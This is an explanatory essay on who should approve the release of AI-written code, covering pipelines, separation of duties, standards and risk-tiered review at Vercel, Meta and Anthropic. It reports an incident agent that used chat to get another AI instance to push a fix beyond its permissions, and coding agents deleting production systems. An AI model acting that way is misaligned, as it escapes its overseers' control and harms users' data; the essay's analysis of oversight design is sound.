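# Releasing AI-generated code: independent validation, human approval and recovery

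## How a code change reaches users, and what AI changed

Most software companies put several steps between an edit to the code and the people who use the product. Automated tests run on the edit, a colleague reads it, and engineers install the new version and watch it for trouble. These steps developed when one person wrote the code and another approved it. At some companies, much of the code is now written by coding agents, which are AI systems that read and edit code, run commands and tests, and repeat until a task is done. In some cases these agents also review, approve and merge code. At the AI company Anthropic, the model Claude writes about 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase, according to Clinton in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*.

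Someone has to settle who or what may decide to release AI-generated code to users, and what a company should have ready for when that decision is wrong. This section starts with the steps a code change goes through before release, because people who argue about "approval" often have different steps in mind.

### From a request to a merge

Customers of an imaginary online shop want a button that downloads their invoices. First, a product manager decides to build it and writes a ticket, a short note in a tracking system. The ticket deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it may be the only written statement of what the change is for, and every later check depends on somebody having understood it.

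An author, human or agent, then writes the code on a branch, a working copy that users never touch. The author makes many small decisions, nearly all of them alone, such as how to look up the invoice and whether to write the PDF code or use a ready-made package from the internet. The version control system, which stores every past state of the code, records each edit with a date and an account name but rarely the reason for it. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, suggests tracking every change to an individual account. That used to come close to identifying the person who made the change, but agents now act through people's accounts too.

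When the work looks finished, the author opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that needs checks and approval before it joins the shared code. Engineers at Meta call this a diff and submit it with a description and a test plan (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*). Opening a pull request does not commit anyone to anything, but it creates a page that collects check results, comments and approvals. That page is most of what an auditor will find later.

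The checks start automatically. A server builds the program, runs its tests and scans the new code for common kinds of security hole. The company can make any of these checks required, so that the hosting platform blocks the merge until the check passes. People choose beforehand which checks to require and what each one looks for. But on GitHub, where many companies keep their code, a skipped check satisfies the requirement just as a successful one does, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*. Any person or tool with write access can also set a check's result, unless an administrator has tied that check to a particular app.

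Next a reviewer reads the change, comments on it, and either approves it or asks for more work. According to Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, the team behind Anthropic's coding agent uses review to find problems before they ship and to spread an understanding of the code across the team. An approval is, at best, evidence only of the search for problems. The platform records who approved, when, and which version of the code they reviewed, which matters because an author can push new edits after the approval. GitHub can optionally cancel old approvals when the code changes, or require approval of the latest edits from someone other than the person who last pushed. In large companies review is more than a courtesy, and Microsoft's *Branch protections rules and review requirements* describes reviews as formal controls and as part of an organization's audit trail.

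The merge then adds the change to the shared code. Branch protection, a group of platform settings, blocks the merge until the change has the required approvals and has passed the required checks. A person can then merge it, or the platform can do so automatically. Two changes can each pass the checks alone and still break each other, so busy teams add a merge queue, which reruns the checks on each change combined with the newest shared code and the changes ahead of it in line. By default, GitHub does not apply branch protection rules to administrators, so a merged change with no approvals does not necessarily mean that anything malfunctioned.

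### From a merge to users

After the merge, a build server turns the invoice button's source code into a program that can run. Little is left to decide at this point except which code and outside packages go in, and the build configuration mostly determines that. Booth and colleagues recommend keeping provenance data, which records where each component came from, for every release, along with the release files. If the shop's new button depends on an outside PDF package, the provenance data should list it.

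Deploying a change means putting the new version on the machines that run it. Many teams deploy automatically after each merge. Others require a second approval, which may come from different people than the code reviewers. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, a company can name up to six people or teams as approvers for a deployment, only one of whom has to approve, and can add a delay of up to 30 days. It can also turn on an option that stops whoever started a deployment from approving it. Before GitHub's *Actions* (2023) announced this option, a required reviewer could start a deployment to a protected system and approve it alone.

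Release means letting users reach the new version or feature. For many teams, release and deployment are the same event, as James Shore's *Feature Flags* points out. Other teams separate them with a feature flag, a switch that turns a feature on or off without a new deployment. *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017) presents the benefit as being able to change what a system does without changing its code. In the usual routine, as described by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, a team deploys with the feature off so that customers don't see it, turns it on later, and turns it off again if there is trouble.

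The shop could deploy its button on Monday with the flag off, show it to its own staff on Tuesday and give it to a few customers on Wednesday. A canary release similarly sends a small share of traffic to a whole new version first, while engineers compare it with the old one. The person who decides to widen the audience may be a product manager who has never seen the code. That decision will probably be recorded in the flag system's log, separately from the pull request.

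The last step is monitoring, in which engineers or automated alarms track error rates and logs, and someone decides whether to leave the change alone, fix it or undo it. It can be undone with a revert, which is a new change that undoes the earlier one in the code, or a rollback, which returns the running system to an earlier version. Monitoring leaves a record of alerts and, if things went badly, an incident report.

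Merge, deployment and release differ in who gets hurt by a mistake. A bad merge first hurts colleagues, who build their next work on it. A bad deployment can hurt customers even while the feature flag is off, because the new code may crash the server when it starts. A bad release gives customers a faulty feature. The people approving each step also know different things. At the merge, for example, nobody has seen the change run under real traffic.

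This is why "a human approved it" is an incomplete statement. The reviewer who approved the merge may have assumed that someone else would decide whether to release the change. If the company deploys every merge automatically and uses no flags, the reviewer made that decision by approving the merge, and so exercised release authority (the right to decide that a change may reach users), perhaps without knowing it. A rule in the deployment software can also hold this authority instead of a person.

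### Separation of duties

Most of the approvals along this path enforce separation of duties, the rule that whoever makes a change may not be the only one to approve it. Accountants used this rule long before programmers did. It guards against honest mistakes, since authors tend to read what they meant to write. It also guards against dishonesty, because an employee who wants to plant a back door needs an accomplice or a careless reviewer.

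SLSA's *Source*, part of a public standard for protecting software against tampering, has four levels. At the highest, two different trusted persons must agree to every change on a protected branch. The standard defines a "trusted person" as a human. The two can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers, and they must agree to the final version, including anything the author added during review.

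SLSA allows an organization to give a "trusted robot" a standing exception, and lists Dependabot, a bot that proposes updates to outside packages, as an example. The robot must work in explicitly defined contexts, and no single person may be able to influence its identity or its code. Whether a coding agent could qualify is debatable, because a single developer can't rewrite the agent's software but does write the instructions that largely determine its output.

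If the agent doesn't qualify, a change it uploads in its own name needs two human reviewers. The same change needs only one if a developer uploads it, because the developer counts as the other person.

Separation of duties forbids self-approval, meaning approval of a change by its author or by an agent the author controls. It does not guarantee independent validation, in which someone or something that does not share the author's assumptions checks the change against what was requested. For example, two engineers can follow the rule and still ship the wrong button if they both misread the ticket in the same way.

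### What coding agents changed

The most obvious effect of AI is an increase in the number of code changes. Anthropic (2026) reports an average of about 2,500 merged changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September. The September figure appears to be a peak, not an average. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes the company's own chart, which shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on September 9. The early September rate is roughly seven times the May average, and the peak is about twelve times. Anthropic says its bottleneck is now in source control, builds and automated testing, which it had built for the volume of changes that people produce.

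Adams and colleagues found that lines of code per human-merged change at Meta rose 105.9 percent in a year. Changes per developer rose 51 percent, and the researchers attribute more than 80 percent of the growth to agentic AI. If both figures hold for the same developers, each now produces about three times as much code to check. Reviewers have not kept up. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has been falling, and in some large groups thousands of changes were waiting for review.

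Smaller companies are affected too. *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, from the monitoring software company Honeycomb, describes a similar increase in pull requests, at a much lower volume.

These are the companies' own accounts, and the number of merges is a poor measure of useful work because an agent can split one job into any number of changes. The number still matters for approval, because a person or an automated system must approve each change. Anthropic and Meta have both built systems that let some changes through without a human reviewer.

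AI also means that one system can now fill several roles that the release path was supposed to keep separate. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, calls Claude the company's "primary creator and reviewer" of code. An internal Claude agent merges more than half of all code, while engineers set the direction and are responsible for final approval. When an alarm goes off in production, Claude reads the logs, looks for the cause, and writes the incident report and sometimes the fix.

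Meta has a comparable agent for routine upkeep, called RACER. Adams and colleagues report that it was landing about 3,000 changes a week, 59 percent of them without human revisions. In one mode, it finds problems on quality dashboards, creates tasks, writes the changes and assigns reviewers.

Companies can still give these roles to separate agents with separate permissions, and Anthropic does. Clinton describes one case in which that separation was not enough. The agent that investigates incidents cannot deploy a fix, but posting messages is one of the few things it has permission to do. After a model upgrade, it used the office chat system, on its own initiative, to ask another Claude instance that could write code to push the fix. A human review step caught the attempt.

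### Four failures and three answers

The invoice button can go wrong in four ways that affect who should approve it. The agent may write insecure code, such as a page that lets one customer read another's invoice by changing the number in the web address. It may add hidden dependencies, such as the dozen further packages that come with the PDF package, which nobody at the shop chose. It may write tests that check the wrong requirement. Suppose customers wanted the invoice exactly as the shop issued it, but the agent took the ticket to mean a new one at today's prices. Its tests would check for today's prices, and they would all pass. Finally, the developer who prompted the agent may in effect approve their own release by having a second agent click "approve" on a platform that accepts the click. In any of these cases, the shop's record of the release could still be complete and tidy.

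People who want to prevent such releases disagree about who or what should approve them. Some want a person to approve every release, regardless of how small the change is or whether a person or an AI wrote it. Others want people to approve the dangerous changes and automation to approve the rest. A third group would replace human approval with automated checks and release any change that passes.

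## The case for a person approving every release

The better arguments for human approval are that a company or a court can hold a person responsible, that a person knows things nobody put in the repository (the store of code and its history), and that a person can refuse to approve a release. These arguments don't depend on approvers being good at finding bugs, and most defenders admit that approvers miss them.

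### Someone to hold responsible

The programmer Mark Seemann concedes a good deal to the opposing view before making his argument about responsibility. In July 2026 Robert C. Martin, who wrote the programming manual *Clean Code*, announced that he no longer read the code his agents produced and relied on a battery of tests and quality measures instead. In *Releasing AI-generated software*, Seemann (2026) first wondered how Martin could know the code was correct, then decided that the question was an old programmer's reflex. Programmers have always misread code and missed defects in review. An all-AI process only has to do better than the human one, and Seemann sees no inherent barrier to that.

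Seemann then imagines a company where nobody reads the code and the defect rate is lower than any human team's, though not zero. Most of the remaining defects will be minor, such as a misaligned button, but a few could leave people without flights or insurance, or give a patient a fatal dose of radiation, as software errors in the Therac-25 treatment machine did in the 1980s. After serious harm, a court will look for a person to hold responsible. In Seemann's imaginary trial, a developer explains that the language model wrote the bug. The judge replies that a language model can't be sent to prison, and that the court can sentence the developer, who signed off on the release.

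This argument holds at any defect rate above zero, so it still applies as AI improves. It is therefore stronger than the claim that people catch what machines miss, which could become false next year.

Seemann had made this argument more bluntly in March in a ploeh blog post, *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* (2026). Seemann expects AI companies to say they never meant their systems to run unsupervised, and managers to say they paid the engineer to understand the technical side. The blame therefore falls on the engineer, and Seemann gives the example of James Robert Liang, a Volkswagen engineer who went to prison over the company's emissions scandal.

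Liang pleaded guilty to conspiracy for knowingly helping to build software that cheated emissions tests, so his case doesn't show that courts punish engineers for approving honest mistakes. Seemann thinks the worst an engineer usually faces for a mistake that stays inside a company is losing their job.

Holding an approver responsible protects users only if it changes what the approver does before the release. An engineer who may have to explain a release later probably reads it more carefully, whereas an AI reviewer has no job to lose. But the threat of blame may not be enough. In June 2026 the Danish traffic authority approved Tesla's self-driving system on the condition that the driver remains responsible and pays attention. Seemann expects people to bet that nothing will go wrong, both in cars and in software. An engineer might well accept a small chance of blame to work much faster.

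A company can also make an engineer responsible for a service without requiring her to approve every release. Eric Brandwine, a vice president in Amazon's security organization, favors something close to this, according to *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026). Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record that it acted on behalf of a named employee. If Brandwine's agent writes a script that causes an outage, he accepts responsibility for the outage, whether or not he approved that step.

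Defenders of approval can reply that it is unfair to blame an engineer for a release she never saw and had no chance to stop. This seems right, but it only means that she needs a real opportunity to stop releases, which she could have without being required to sign each one.

### Knowledge outside the repository, and the power to refuse

A person approving a release may know relevant facts that usually aren't in the repository, such as that the accountants are closing the books tonight or that the biggest customer's software still expects the old file format. With the misread invoice ticket, a reviewer who had talked to the support staff might know that customers want the original invoice for their tax returns. She could then stop the release even if she found no bugs in the code.

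In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), David Loker of CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, described a case in which an AI assistant lacked context about the company's system. Its code looked valid but rested on false assumptions about that system, and would have taken down the production database. A quick review might have missed the problem. The case therefore supports careful review by somebody who knows the system, but gives little support to letting just anybody approve a release.

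This advantage may shrink, because an agent can read whatever a company writes down, and companies that use agents have a good reason to write more down. The advantage would remain for knowledge that nobody thought to record, or that has changed since somebody recorded it. Large old systems can involve a lot of such knowledge, and Loker points out that they have less documentation for an AI to find.

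A required check can block a merge, but only for reasons its designers thought of. A person can also object that the feature is a bad idea, that the timing is wrong, or that the request itself looks strange. An AI reviewer can raise objections like these, but a person is supposed to have the standing in the company to hold out until somebody answers. A human review step also caught the attempt by Anthropic's incident agent to get around its permissions.

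A person's ability to refuse matters most before a step that is hard to reverse. Nolan reports that Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, let Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code make and carry out changes to a website from start to finish. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation wrongly identified what was safe to delete and erased the live system, including a database with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS and later wrote that he had removed the safety checks that should have prevented the deletion. A request for approval might have prevented it too, if he had read the request.

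An approver can have the formal power to refuse a release but little practical freedom to use it. For example, a junior engineer with forty changes waiting and a manager who counts merges will rarely say no.

### The Kiro incident at Amazon

Amazon's public argument about this began with a 13-hour interruption at AWS in mid-December 2025. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to change a system that customers use to examine their cloud costs. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment the system ran in.

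Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools the same permissions as that person. The engineers did not need a second person's approval for the changes, though they normally would have. One senior employee called the outages small but "entirely foreseeable".

Amazon published a reply blaming user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. The interruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 geographic regions, and the company received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. The newspaper had also reported an earlier disruption involving Q Developer, another Amazon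 AI tool. Amazon denies that any second event affected AWS.

The two accounts differ much more on what to blame than on what happened. Amazon did not deny that AI was involved, but called its involvement a coincidence. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment with an ordinary script. But this supports the case for a second approval, because if the danger lay in the permissions, a second reviewer is useful whether an engineer or an agent makes the change. One of the safeguards Amazon added afterwards was mandatory peer review for production access, meaning access to the systems that customers use.

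The incident is weaker evidence for human code review. An agent acted directly on a running system and, as far as the published accounts show, nobody merged a bad pull request. A rule that covered only merges would not have applied.

### The March outages and the disputed rule

On March 2, 2026, customers of Amazon's online store saw wrong delivery times at checkout. NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report on internal documents, says the incident led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and lists the AI tool Q as one of the triggers. A much larger outage on March 5 led to 6.3 million lost orders, according to the same documents. Someone had deployed a change to production without using the formal documentation and approval process.

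The March 5 outage lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices and their account information. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) counts four high-severity incidents that week, based on the Financial Times' reporting. The following Tuesday, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the shop's infrastructure, used a weekly meeting to examine them. A document for the meeting at first included "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions.

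Those documents also included possible causes other than AI. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, an extract from the Business Insider report, mentions updates that spread too widely because the systems distributing them lacked safeguards, and corrupted data that took hours to repair. In some failures, there was no requirement for two people to authorize a change, or somebody had bypassed it.

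*'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for their AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Rogelberg that no such requirement exists.

In its public statement, Amazon also rejected reports that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. According to Amazon, only one of the incidents discussed at the meeting involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon considers the cause unrelated to AI and blames its systems for letting one team's error spread further than it should have. Amazon also said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions but that other outlets went on repeating them.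 *Governing AI Agents*, Wharton business school's advice to executives, still presents the disputed requirement for additional senior reviews as Amazon's actual response.

The evidence is better for a different set of restrictions. Treadwell's internal document, as quoted by NDTV, announced "temporary safety practices" that would bring "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shop. For 90 days, engineers working on about 335 critical systems had to get two people to review their changes, use an internal documentation and approval tool, and pass automated checks against Amazon's reliability rules. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports both these measures and Amazon's denial. They are consistent if the reset covered every change to those systems, no matter who or what wrote it, because Amazon would then have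 tightened its approvals without adopting a rule about AI. This is a guess, since Amazon's statement doesn't mention the reset.

The March 5 outage matters most to the question of human approval, because it was the most damaging of the outages with published figures and the change behind it had skipped the approval process. But nobody outside Amazon can tell whether an approver would have noticed the problem, and the skipped process also included documentation. The wiki incident is a harder case for defenders of approval, because an engineer was already involved and followed the bad advice. A second engineer might have stopped it, but only if they knew that the wiki was out of date.

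Amazon's experience supports requiring a second approval for changes that can stop millions of orders. It offers little support for approving every release by hand, since Amazon applied the extra reviews only to selected systems and only for three months. It also doesn't show that AI-written code caused the outages, which Amazon denies.

### What the laws and standards require

Very few regulations and audit standards require a human to look at each change, and most require less than people assume. Companies still often defend human approval by saying that an auditor or a regulator demands it.

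The clearest requirement for human approval is SLSA's rule that two trusted humans must agree to every change on a protected branch. But SLSA is voluntary, and the rule applies only at its highest source level. At the next level down, a company must continuously enforce its own technical controls, which need not include two-person review.

PCI DSS, the security standard that card companies impose by contract on businesses handling card data, requires a second human only if the business reviews code by hand. Under requirement 6.2.3 of version 4.0.1, custom software must be reviewed before release to find and correct vulnerabilities, but people need not do the review. If they do, under requirement 6.2.3.1 the reviewer must not be the author and must know code review and secure coding, and management must approve the result before release. Someone formally responsible for release control can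 count as management if they neither wrote nor reviewed the code, so manual review can involve three people. A business that reviews code with automated tools is not subject to 6.2.3.1, but requirement 6.5.1 still applies to each production change. It requires documented approval by "authorized parties", security testing, and a procedure for returning to a secure state if the change fails.

Under PCI DSS, a business that uses human reviewers needs more signatures than one that uses a scanner, which creates an odd incentive to use the scanner. PCI DSS also leaves open who the "author" is when a developer prompts an agent. If the agent is the author, the developer could perhaps count as the independent reviewer, but if the developer is the author, somebody else has to review the code. Treating the developer as the author is safer, because the developer has probably already decided what the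 code is supposed to do and will read it with that in mind.

SOC 2 is a report in which an outside accountant assesses the controls of a company that provides services to others. Customers often ask for these reports, so the standard strongly influences how software companies work. Criterion CC8.1 requires the company to authorize, design, test, approve and implement changes in a way that meets its objectives. The process must be controlled and documented, but the criterion does not specify a human approver or a second person for each change. A separate criterion, CC6.3, calls for companies to consider separation of duties when they grant access.

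In practice, the controls a company describes for SOC 2 bind it more tightly than the criterion does, and they are often the source of the claim that "SOC 2 requires human review." The accountant tests whether the company followed the controls it described. If the description says that a colleague approves every pull request, the accountant may report an unapproved one as an exception. The company could write a different control, provided that it still satisfies the criterion and the accountant finds it adequate.

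Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the management of public companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also attest to those controls. This includes software, because a program that calculates revenue is only as trustworthy as the controls over changes to it. The US auditing standard for these assessments, AS 2201, therefore lets auditors rely on earlier tests of an automated calculation only if controls over program changes are effective. COSO, the control framework that most companies use, calls for separation of duties, with alternative controls where separation isn't practical. The Act has no rule about approving code, but in practice companies have to control changes to financial software and are strongly expected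 not to let anyone make them alone. This applies only to systems that feed the accounts, which might include the invoice button but would not include the shop's product photos.

Sarbanes-Oxley does require a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify its financial reports, and they face criminal penalties for knowingly certifying false ones. The law imposes Seemann's kind of accountability, but on two executives for periodic reports rather than on an engineer for a release.

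Under version 1.1 of NIST's secure development framework, published in 2022, an organization decides whether to use code review (a person reads the code), code analysis (tools look for problems), or both. In one of the framework's examples, the owner of a piece of code approves changes that others make to it. The examples are suggestions, so the framework does not require human review or approval by a second person.

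The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU, but generally not an ordinary online shop's website. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product, or that a severe incident has affected its security. The main duties start on December 11, 2027. They include assessing cybersecurity risks, building the product with security appropriate to those risks, and regularly testing and reviewing that security. None of these duties requires a person to approve each change. Someone must sign a declaration that the product conforms to the law, but the declaration covers the product as a whole.

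The EU's new Product Liability Directive doesn't require a person to approve releases. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from defects, including defects that arrive in an update under the manufacturer's control. The injured person doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless, so a manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that a diligent engineer approved the update. Records still matter because a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to do so.

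Compensation under the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. A customer who only lost money on a wrong invoice would need a different legal claim. For Seemann's argument, it matters that the directive makes companies liable, not the engineer who signed off. She may still be answerable under criminal law or to her employer, but the company can't transfer its own liability to her by having her click "approve".

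### Approval without reading

If the law rarely requires human approval for each change, the case for requiring it depends on whether that approval does any good. One objection is that people who must approve every change will approve some without reading them. Brandwine says that people who make repeated approval decisions for AI agents do a good job at first, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly" a poor one. He compares them to emergency room staff, who run to every alarm on the first day but stop responding after enough false ones.

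Brandwine is talking mainly about approving an agent's actions one after another, which is more monotonous than reviewing code. Hembree also notes that Amazon sells AI agents and would profit if customers stopped requiring human approval. Still, the same mechanism could plausibly affect code review. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so heavily that they "stop reviewing the code altogether".

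At Anthropic's early September rate of about 17,000 merges a day, spending even ten minutes reviewing each change, which is not long for code that somebody else's agent wrote, would take more than 2,800 hours a day, or the full working day of about 350 people. A company merging at that rate either slows its agents down, hires many reviewers, or gets approvals from people who have barely read the code.

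Careless approval also undermines the argument from responsibility. The engineer who approved the release will take the blame for a defect she had no realistic chance of finding, while the company can point to a human in its process. According to Hembree, IBM has called this "liability laundering". Counting reviews can encourage careless approval, because a reviewer under pressure to raise the count can do so most easily by reading less. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) published a memo to Amazon's engineers acknowledging that the company has sometimes used counts of code changes and reviews to track the effects of AI. The memo calls such metrics deeply flawed because they are disconnected from what matters.

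Defenders of universal approval can propose two ways to keep the reviewers' workload manageable. A company can group many merges into one release and have a person approve that. This reduces the number of approvals, but each one covers more code, and when something breaks, engineers have more changes to search through. The company can instead limit how many changes an agent may submit. This addresses the workload directly, but it gives up much of the speed that made the company want agents.

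A more promising answer is to ask less of the approver. She would need to know what the release is for, who could get hurt if it goes wrong, and whether the company can undo it, and she would need the power to say no. She would not have to certify that the code is correct. For the invoice button, a product manager could do this in a few minutes without reading any code. This would preserve most of what makes a human approver valuable on this view, since she can take responsibility, apply outside knowledge and refuse a release without reading every line. It would do little to find the hole that lets one customer open another's invoice, so the company would need another way to catch it. And if the product manager had to answer the same questions fifty times a day, mostly about trivial changes, she would probably stop thinking about them too.

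## The case for matching approval to the risk of the change

The shop could spare its product manager most of those fifty questions by asking her only about changes that could do real harm. A company that takes this middle position sorts its changes into risk tiers, each with its own approval rule. Changing a button's color might need no human approver, while changing the invoice page might need one and changing the payment system might need two.

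The argument starts with reviewers' limited time. A reviewer who splits an hour equally among twelve changes spends five minutes on each. If ten of them fix typos, she spends too long on those and not nearly long enough on the other two. The value of a review depends on how likely the change is to contain a defect, how much harm the defect would do, and how likely the reviewer is to notice it. Reviewing a dangerous change can still be a poor use of her time if an automated test would catch the problem more reliably. Wang similarly calls "did a human read the code?" an imprecise proxy for what could go wrong and which check would catch it.

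Figures from some companies suggest that when every change needs approval, reviewers give each one less attention. Vercel, which hosts websites for other companies, used to require human approval for every change in one of its largest repositories. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that people approved more than half of the pull requests without a comment and 18 percent in under five minutes, while the average change waited 29 hours to merge. Users of Claude Code approve 93 percent of the agent's requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). That rate fits Brandwine's account of fading attention, but it doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests may deserve approval.

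### Vercel's two labels

The Vercel repository holds the company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow and dashboards, and engineers open more than 400 pull requests there in an average week. For each one, Vercel gives Google's Gemini model the title, the description and the diff (the lines added and removed). The model labels a pull request HIGH if it changes authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure. It uses LOW for changes to appearance, tests and documentation, for refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does), and for features behind a flag that is off.

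The model has to quote lines from the diff, then explain its reasoning, and then give the label. Vercel chose this order so that the model would base the label on the code instead of the title. If the model finds no evidence of risk in the code, it labels the change LOW.

According to Vercel, the model rates how much harm a change could do, not whether the code works. A LOW label leads to automatic approval, which satisfies branch protection, but this does not apply to first-time contributors or other untrusted authors. A HIGH label produces a warning, and the change waits for a colleague's review as usual. A change also goes to a person if the model fails. Two hard rules override the model: a change to 100 or more files is always HIGH, and a person must always review changes to code that has designated owners.

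Vercel introduced the system in three phases. At first, the classifier's labels had no effect on anyone's work while the team spent about three weeks adjusting its instructions. Then the labels and the reasons for them appeared on every pull request, with a link for reporting mistakes. In the last phase, changes labeled LOW began to merge without a reviewer.

The company had also decided beforehand to end the trial if reverts or rollbacks rose above three times their usual rate, or if the engineers turned against it. The usual revert rate was 1.7 percent, so the limit was 5.1 percent, which was very loose. If skipping review had raised the revert rate of low-risk changes tenfold, from 0.4 to 4 percent, the rate for the whole repository would have risen to about 3.8 percent, since 58 percent of all changes skipped review, and the trial would have continued.

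Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes they merged without review and 2 of the 513 (0.39 percent) they merged after review. The median unreviewed change merged in half an hour, compared with 2.3 hours for a reviewed one. The busiest time for merging moved from mid-afternoon to between 6 and 10 p.m., which suits authors but may leave fewer colleagues at work if something breaks.

If the attention argument is right, reviewers should also review dangerous changes better, but the results are mixed. Each reviewer's load fell from 13 changes a week to just over 5, and large high-risk changes got their first review after 9 hours instead of almost 25. Reviewers raised security concerns in 27.2 percent of high-risk changes, up from 6.3 percent. The higher figure comes from what Vercel calls stage 2. If that is the phase with visible labels, every change still needed a reviewer's approval,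 so the increase probably came from the labels rather than the lighter load. Reviewers still rubber-stamped about 12 percent of high-risk changes, the same as before.

Only one rollback during the trial involved an incident, and it followed a change to how the site redirects visitors. The classifier had labeled the change HIGH, and a person reviewed, approved and merged it without catching the problem. Vercel rightly points out that the classifier rated this change correctly, but risk tiers protect users only if the people reviewing the top tier catch problems.

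Vercel also had to keep its SOC 2 report, so it involved its head of governance, risk and compliance from the beginning. Vercel argues, correctly, that SOC 2 doesn't specifically require one engineer to review another's work. It also claims that its records improved, because 52 percent of approvals under the old rule had no explanation and every change now has a written risk assessment. That claim is weaker, because the assessment records why a model rated the change harmless and would look just as thorough if the code didn't work.

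### Meta's risk score

Meta's system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), is much larger and treats changes differently depending on their source. Adams and colleagues report that the most lenient treatment goes to scripts that make the same mechanical edit in many places. If a script always produces the same output from the same input, engineers vet it once and its changes can merge without individual review. If a language model writes the edits, each one must pass every later stage, because the next edit may not resemble the last.

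Meta's upkeep agent, RACER, works from runbooks, which are stored instructions for one kind of job, such as removing unused code. Each runbook qualifies separately, based on its past 60 days. In that time, it must have caused no production incidents and few reverts, people must have rejected few of its changes, and it must have merged enough changes to make the record meaningful. Each runbook also has a daily limit of up to 2,000 changes. Meta permanently bars runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas. Whatever the source of a change, Meta excludes open-source code, code that requires additional reviews, and code that falls under Sarbanes-Oxley.

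The remaining changes get a Diff Risk Score, a machine-learned prediction of how likely a change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. Meta sets thresholds as percentiles. P20 admits only the 20 percent of changes with the lowest scores, and P50 admits the lower half. Runbooks with a good record get P50 and other bots get P20. The default for changes written by people is P5, much stricter even for an experienced engineer than for a proven bot, because a bot repeats one narrow task while an engineer could make any kind of change. Each organization within Meta can set its own thresholds, and one has relaxed them so much for bots that the score filters out almost none of their changes.

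A language model then reads the code. It checks whether each edit is of a safe kind, such as formatting or added logging, and looks for signs of risk, such as logic errors or security holes. It can approve a change only if every edit is of a safe kind and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. If it finds any sign of risk, it sends the change to a person. The change must also pass final conventional automated checks. Approved bot changes then wait for a set period before they merge, so a person can still reject them.

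Changes written by people can pass at two levels. At the lower level, the author may merge immediately and a colleague reviews the code afterwards. At the stricter level, nobody has to review it. The author can always ask for a human reviewer instead.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The reviewed changes had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the production incident rate of Meta's other changes. Adams and colleagues also report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%". A duration can't fall by more than 100%, so they presumably mean that changes reviewed by people took several times as long.

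Meta relaxed a threshold from P25 to P50, and the researchers conclude that this did not make the system less safe. But they cite the same overall ratios, a third and a fiftieth, and do not give separate figures for before and after the change. Incidents could have risen modestly after the change without readers being able to tell from those ratios.

### None, one or two people at Anthropic

The Claude Code team places human approval near the end of a long series of checks. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reads the change in a fresh session. Once the pull request is open, the required checks run. Several agents look for bugs in parallel while others vote on whether each finding is real, and a separate pass looks for security problems. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge. A classifier determines whether the change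 needs approval from nobody, one person or two. After the merge, employees use the new version before customers do, and flags and rollback are available if something goes wrong.

Some parts of the code always need a person's approval, including billing, the auto-updater and the files that configure the automated checks, according to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026). The auto-updater is a good choice for this list because a small mistake there could leave customers unable to receive the fix. An agent's approval never counts as a person's. Paddo objects that every AI reviewer in this process is the same model.

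The team has also had to control the AI reviewers. After one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, the team told the reviewer to stop after three rounds and ask the author to rethink. The team also turns every past incident into a test case for the reviewer, and keeps a change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model only if the reviewer's score improves.

Wang says the goal is for most changes to merge with at most one human in the loop and no increase in reverts or incidents. That human can be the author, so a change may merge without anyone else having read the code.

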